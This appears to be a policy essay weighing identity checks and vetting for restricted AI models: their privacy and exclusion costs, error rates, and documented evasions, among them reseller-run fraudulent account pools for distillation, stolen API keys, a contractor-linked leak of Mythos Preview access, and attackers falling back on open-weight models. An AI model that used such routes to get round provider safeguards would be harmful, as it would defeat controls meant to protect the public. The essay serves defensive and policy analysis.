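With a cryptographic proof, a user could avoid handing over an identity document. A government or professional body would issue a signed digital certificate to the user's phone. The phone could then prove one fact from it, such as that the user is over 18 or holds a security qualification, without revealing a name or date of birth. Some designs also give the user a different fixed pseudonym on each website, so a provider could recognise a banned user who returned.

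This works only if trusted bodies issue such certificates and developers accept them. Anthropic's check currently refuses digital IDs, including driving licences stored on a phone. A proof that hides the user's name would also be of little use for checking sanctions lists or identifying a suspect after an attack, unless some authority could uncover the name. Users would then have to trust that authority instead.

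### Monitoring and data retention

The second drawback is that the provider keeps a record of what users ask and what the model answers. With Fable 5, in June 2026, Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention for organisations that previously had "zero data retention", meaning it didn't store their prompts and answers. Anthropic says it already stored them for users on its consumer plans. The rule applied to ordinary use of Fable, so an organisation could lose privacy without asking for any dangerous capability.

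*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that Anthropic needs stored conversations to connect the parts of an attack that someone has spread over many sessions and accounts. But many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model whose developer stored their data. Their records may include legal advice or drug-safety reports that only certain employees are allowed to see.

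Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, is meant to satisfy both sides:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated system examines a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse.
3. The system sends its warnings to the customer.
4. The customer's staff investigate, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the records.

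Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer's cloud provider charges for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must also provide staff to handle the warnings.

This arrangement should work well when an honest company has a rogue employee or an intruder in its systems. It is much weaker when the company itself is the attacker, because the warnings would go to the people under suspicion, so the design depends on vetting the organisation carefully at the start.

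In early December the system was still not generally available. Until it is, some organisations have exemptions that let them keep zero data retention, even for the Cyber Verification Program. Other members of the programme must let Anthropic retain their data. OpenAI treats zero data retention as separate from Daybreak approval, so passing its vetting doesn't bring more privacy. An independent researcher is unlikely to get a special arrangement and will usually have to let the developer store their data.

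### People without the right papers or employer

The third drawback is that some people can't complete the checks. Anthropic refuses photocopies, student cards, employee badges and temporary paper IDs. That could shut out a refugee with only temporary papers, or someone waiting for a replacement passport. A user whose verification fails can try again or contact the company, which helps if the photo was blurred but may not if the user doesn't have an accepted document.

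The independent researcher can pass the identity check but has no employer. Anthropic accepts professional certificates and published research as evidence that a company's team is competent, yet she can't get into Red Team Access with the same certificate when she applies alone. A company has some safeguards that she may lack, such as devices it controls and managers who approve each test. But a developer could require equivalent safeguards of individuals, such as working only on a monitored machine and testing only targets whose owners have confirmed that they gave permission.

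## How far the checks stop malicious users

These drawbacks are justified only if the checks keep out enough malicious users. Such users are rare, so even an accurate check wrongly rejects far more honest users than it admits malicious ones.

### Mistakes in both directions

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest.

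| | Applicants | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | 19,998 | 979,902 |

The checks admit ten malicious users and refuse about 20,000 legitimate ones. Only one in 223 refused applicants is malicious, so a refusal is very weak evidence of malicious intent, and applicants need a way to appeal.

The 2% may be too low. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products that verify identity online and found that they wrongly rejected from about 10% to about 50% of genuine users. At 10%, about 100,000 honest applicants would fail on the first attempt, though some would pass on a second.

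Whether ten malicious users are too many depends on what each can do. If each would steal $50,000, the check cuts the losses from $5 million to $500,000, and the victims can be repaid. Nobody can undo a mass-casualty attack, so the important figure in that case is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. If each of *n* attackers independently succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

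If *p* is 1%, cutting the number of attackers from 100 to ten lowers the chance of an attack from 63% to about 10%. If *p* is 10%, as it might be with a more capable model, the chance falls from almost 100% to 65%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the ten who pass are likely to be better prepared than the 90 who fail. Developers therefore have good reason to block the most dangerous help even for vetted users.

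### What a true identity reveals

Some attackers have the kind of background reviewers look for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude against roughly fifty organisations. Two members were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. A different attacker broke into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Anthropic accepts a similar record, a recent credit for finding a published flaw, as proof from firms that apply for Red Team Access.

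The intent of institutions is no easier to judge. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served harmful ends. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably detect intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. But vetting is limited too, because knowing the institution did not show which projects were dangerous.

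A verified name helps more after an attack, though investigators can sometimes identify users without one. Anthropic, for example, used technical data attached to requests to trace some fraudulent accounts to individual researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A verified name would help most against careful attackers, because they leave fewer clues.

The prospect of being identified probably deters some people too. Anthropic lists "cover" among the things thieves gain from a stolen account, because the activity appears to come from its owner. Some attackers evidently care about being traced, but they may respond by using someone else's identity rather than giving up.

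### False and multiple accounts

The largest documented evasions come from companies that wanted to copy a model through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers gained access through fraudulent accounts, with help from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

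Anthropic attributes a later, larger campaign to Alibaba. The first figures come from Anthropic's June letter to two US senators, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* and Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The figures for May to July come from Anthropic's September report on misuse.

| Company | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
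|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | About 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Over 23 million |

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. But according to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI made a similar complaint in a February memo to a congressional committee, saying that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences.

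Monitoring caught these campaigns. In February Anthropic noticed accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A single account would have been hard to spot. The Alibaba accounts in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which is not unusual for someone who uses a model at work.

Anthropic then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most, but the later campaigns were larger. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a US House committee report found that Chinese users had kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after US developers tightened their controls.

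These cases mainly test ordinary sign-up, which is much less strict than the vetting for restricted models. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the public. Requiring a photo ID and a selfie for every account would make creating 25,000 accounts much more expensive but not impossible, because criminals already collect verified accounts elsewhere. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated got false accounts through automated identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces, and took over the sessions of people who had completed genuine checks.

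Someone planning a single attack is also harder to find than a company copying a model. The copying took millions of similar requests, while an attacker may need only one account and a few days.

### Stolen credentials

Thieves can avoid the identity check by taking over a legitimate customer's account. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. In another case, attackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain with it.

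Anthropic's threat investigators eventually disrupted both operations. The delay is understandable because, as Help Net Security points out, requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. The provider has to notice that a customer's behaviour has changed.

In all of these cases the thieves took the keys from customers, and Anthropic says its own systems were not breached. A provider therefore depends on the security of every customer it vets. Theft could do more harm under tiered access, since a vetted customer's key could come with looser safeguards. This is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that some Red Team customers must turn off API keys before they get access.

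Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should help here, since its automated monitoring also looks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials.

### Leaks from vetted organisations

In April 2026 a small group on a private Discord channel gained access to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

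No safeguard had stopped the group by the time of that report. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems. The group seems to have been curious rather than malicious, but a malicious group could have gained access the same way. Anthropic had chosen the participating organisations carefully, but this did not protect against a contractor's employee who was willing to help outsiders.

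In a more determined attempt, the Russian-speaking group that had collected verified accounts attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, after stealing keys from one AI vendor. Its stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen routes and none worked. Restricted access can therefore stop a capable attacker, but contractors and customers have to keep attackers out as well as the developer.

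### What attackers can use instead

Attackers who can't get a restricted model may not need one. In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI tools to steal data from several South Korean financial firms. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), an investigation by the US security company CrowdStrike, traced the activity to servers the attacker had left open to view. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money.

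The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, an open-source program from China that uses a language model to test systems for weaknesses and break into them. It ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI coding program, and people can connect it to other companies' models. The attacker asked Claude Code where to sell stolen Korean data, but press accounts don't establish that a Claude model answered.

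Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, and Meyers replied, "All of it." Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. Regulators confirmed hacks at 16 financial companies in all, exposing about 100,000 people, but the number of firms this attacker reached remains unconfirmed.

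This case counts against the first premise, that people reach dangerous capability mainly through providers that can refuse them. The attacker used hosted models, so providers could in principle have refused service. But CrowdStrike thinks the DeepSeek access probably came through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). Vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't affect resellers of other companies' models. An attacker can also run an open-weight model privately, and the South Korean security company Genians found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky has experimented with this.

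It is weaker evidence about restricted models, because the targets were easy. The attacker got in through systems for employees and loan brokers, and Meyers attributed the breach to "poor hygiene" on those systems. A cheap model was good enough there, but against a well-defended target, an attack that fails with that model could succeed with the best one.

Attackers go to some trouble to use models with controlled access, which suggests that they don't think free models work as well. Some steal keys to use Claude or buy access from resellers, and in one case attackers attacked thirty companies in the hope of reaching an unreleased model. Others use a free model alongside a controlled one. According to the security company Deepwatch, suspected Chinese state operators used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code for carrying out commands in a campaign against systems in Thailand, Taiwan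 and Afghanistan.

### How much time restriction buys

Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, vetting users of the restricted model no longer prevents much misuse. Restricting access therefore delays misuse by at most the time open-weight models take to catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average.

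That figure describes general ability, and the lag in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter. A model that matches the restricted one on tests may still be less reliable in a long attack, so the checks may stay useful for longer. They stop being useful sooner if the restricted model leaks, as Mythos Preview did, or if a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker checks.

Distillation can also shorten the lag. Anthropic found in experiments that copying a frontier model's reasoning can help another model acquire dangerous capabilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about biology or hacking. The copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. A developer that fails to keep out false accounts may therefore help create a substitute that lets malicious users avoid its vetting.

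### The defenders' head start

Supporters of restricted access can reply that even a lead of a few months is useful, because defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model, and those repairs remain after the lead is gone. Project Glasswing is based on this argument.

In a single Firefox release in April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But when Anthropic announced the model that month, it said more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. Mozilla has paid engineers and can send an update straight to its users, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may have neither advantage.

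Even a finished patch protects only those who install it. It can also show attackers where the flaw was, and Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit newly disclosed flaws before everyone has applied the patches. Giving selected defenders a better model also doesn't help an organisation that never tests the vulnerable system. Meyers said of the South Korean firms that a company which tested only its central banking system would have left its employee systems exposed.

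The argument is also much weaker for biology. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than three months. If open-weight models reach a dangerous level in biology, a short head start will not be enough to protect most people.

### Attempts to measure the effect

Anthropic's investigators found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and every cyber case in the company's September report involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. This is encouraging, but vetting alone can't explain it. Fable is open to everyone and relies on classifiers, and it had been available for less than three months when the period ended. The investigators could also count only the misuse they detected.

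A better test would compare misuse by verified and unverified users of the same model under the same safeguards. Even then, a lower rate among verified users might mean only that malicious people had stayed unverified, so the developer would also have to check whether total misuse fell.

Banks have used identity checks for much longer than AI companies have, but the effect of those checks on crime is also hard to measure. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money. This suggests that a lot of it gets past the banks, but the estimate doesn't show how many criminals gave up because a bank would check their identity.

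It is easier to test whether firms carry out the checks at all. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as would-be customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and about a fifth asked for none. An AI developer could test its own access programme in the same way, by submitting applications from invented people with suspicious histories and counting how many its reviewers approve.
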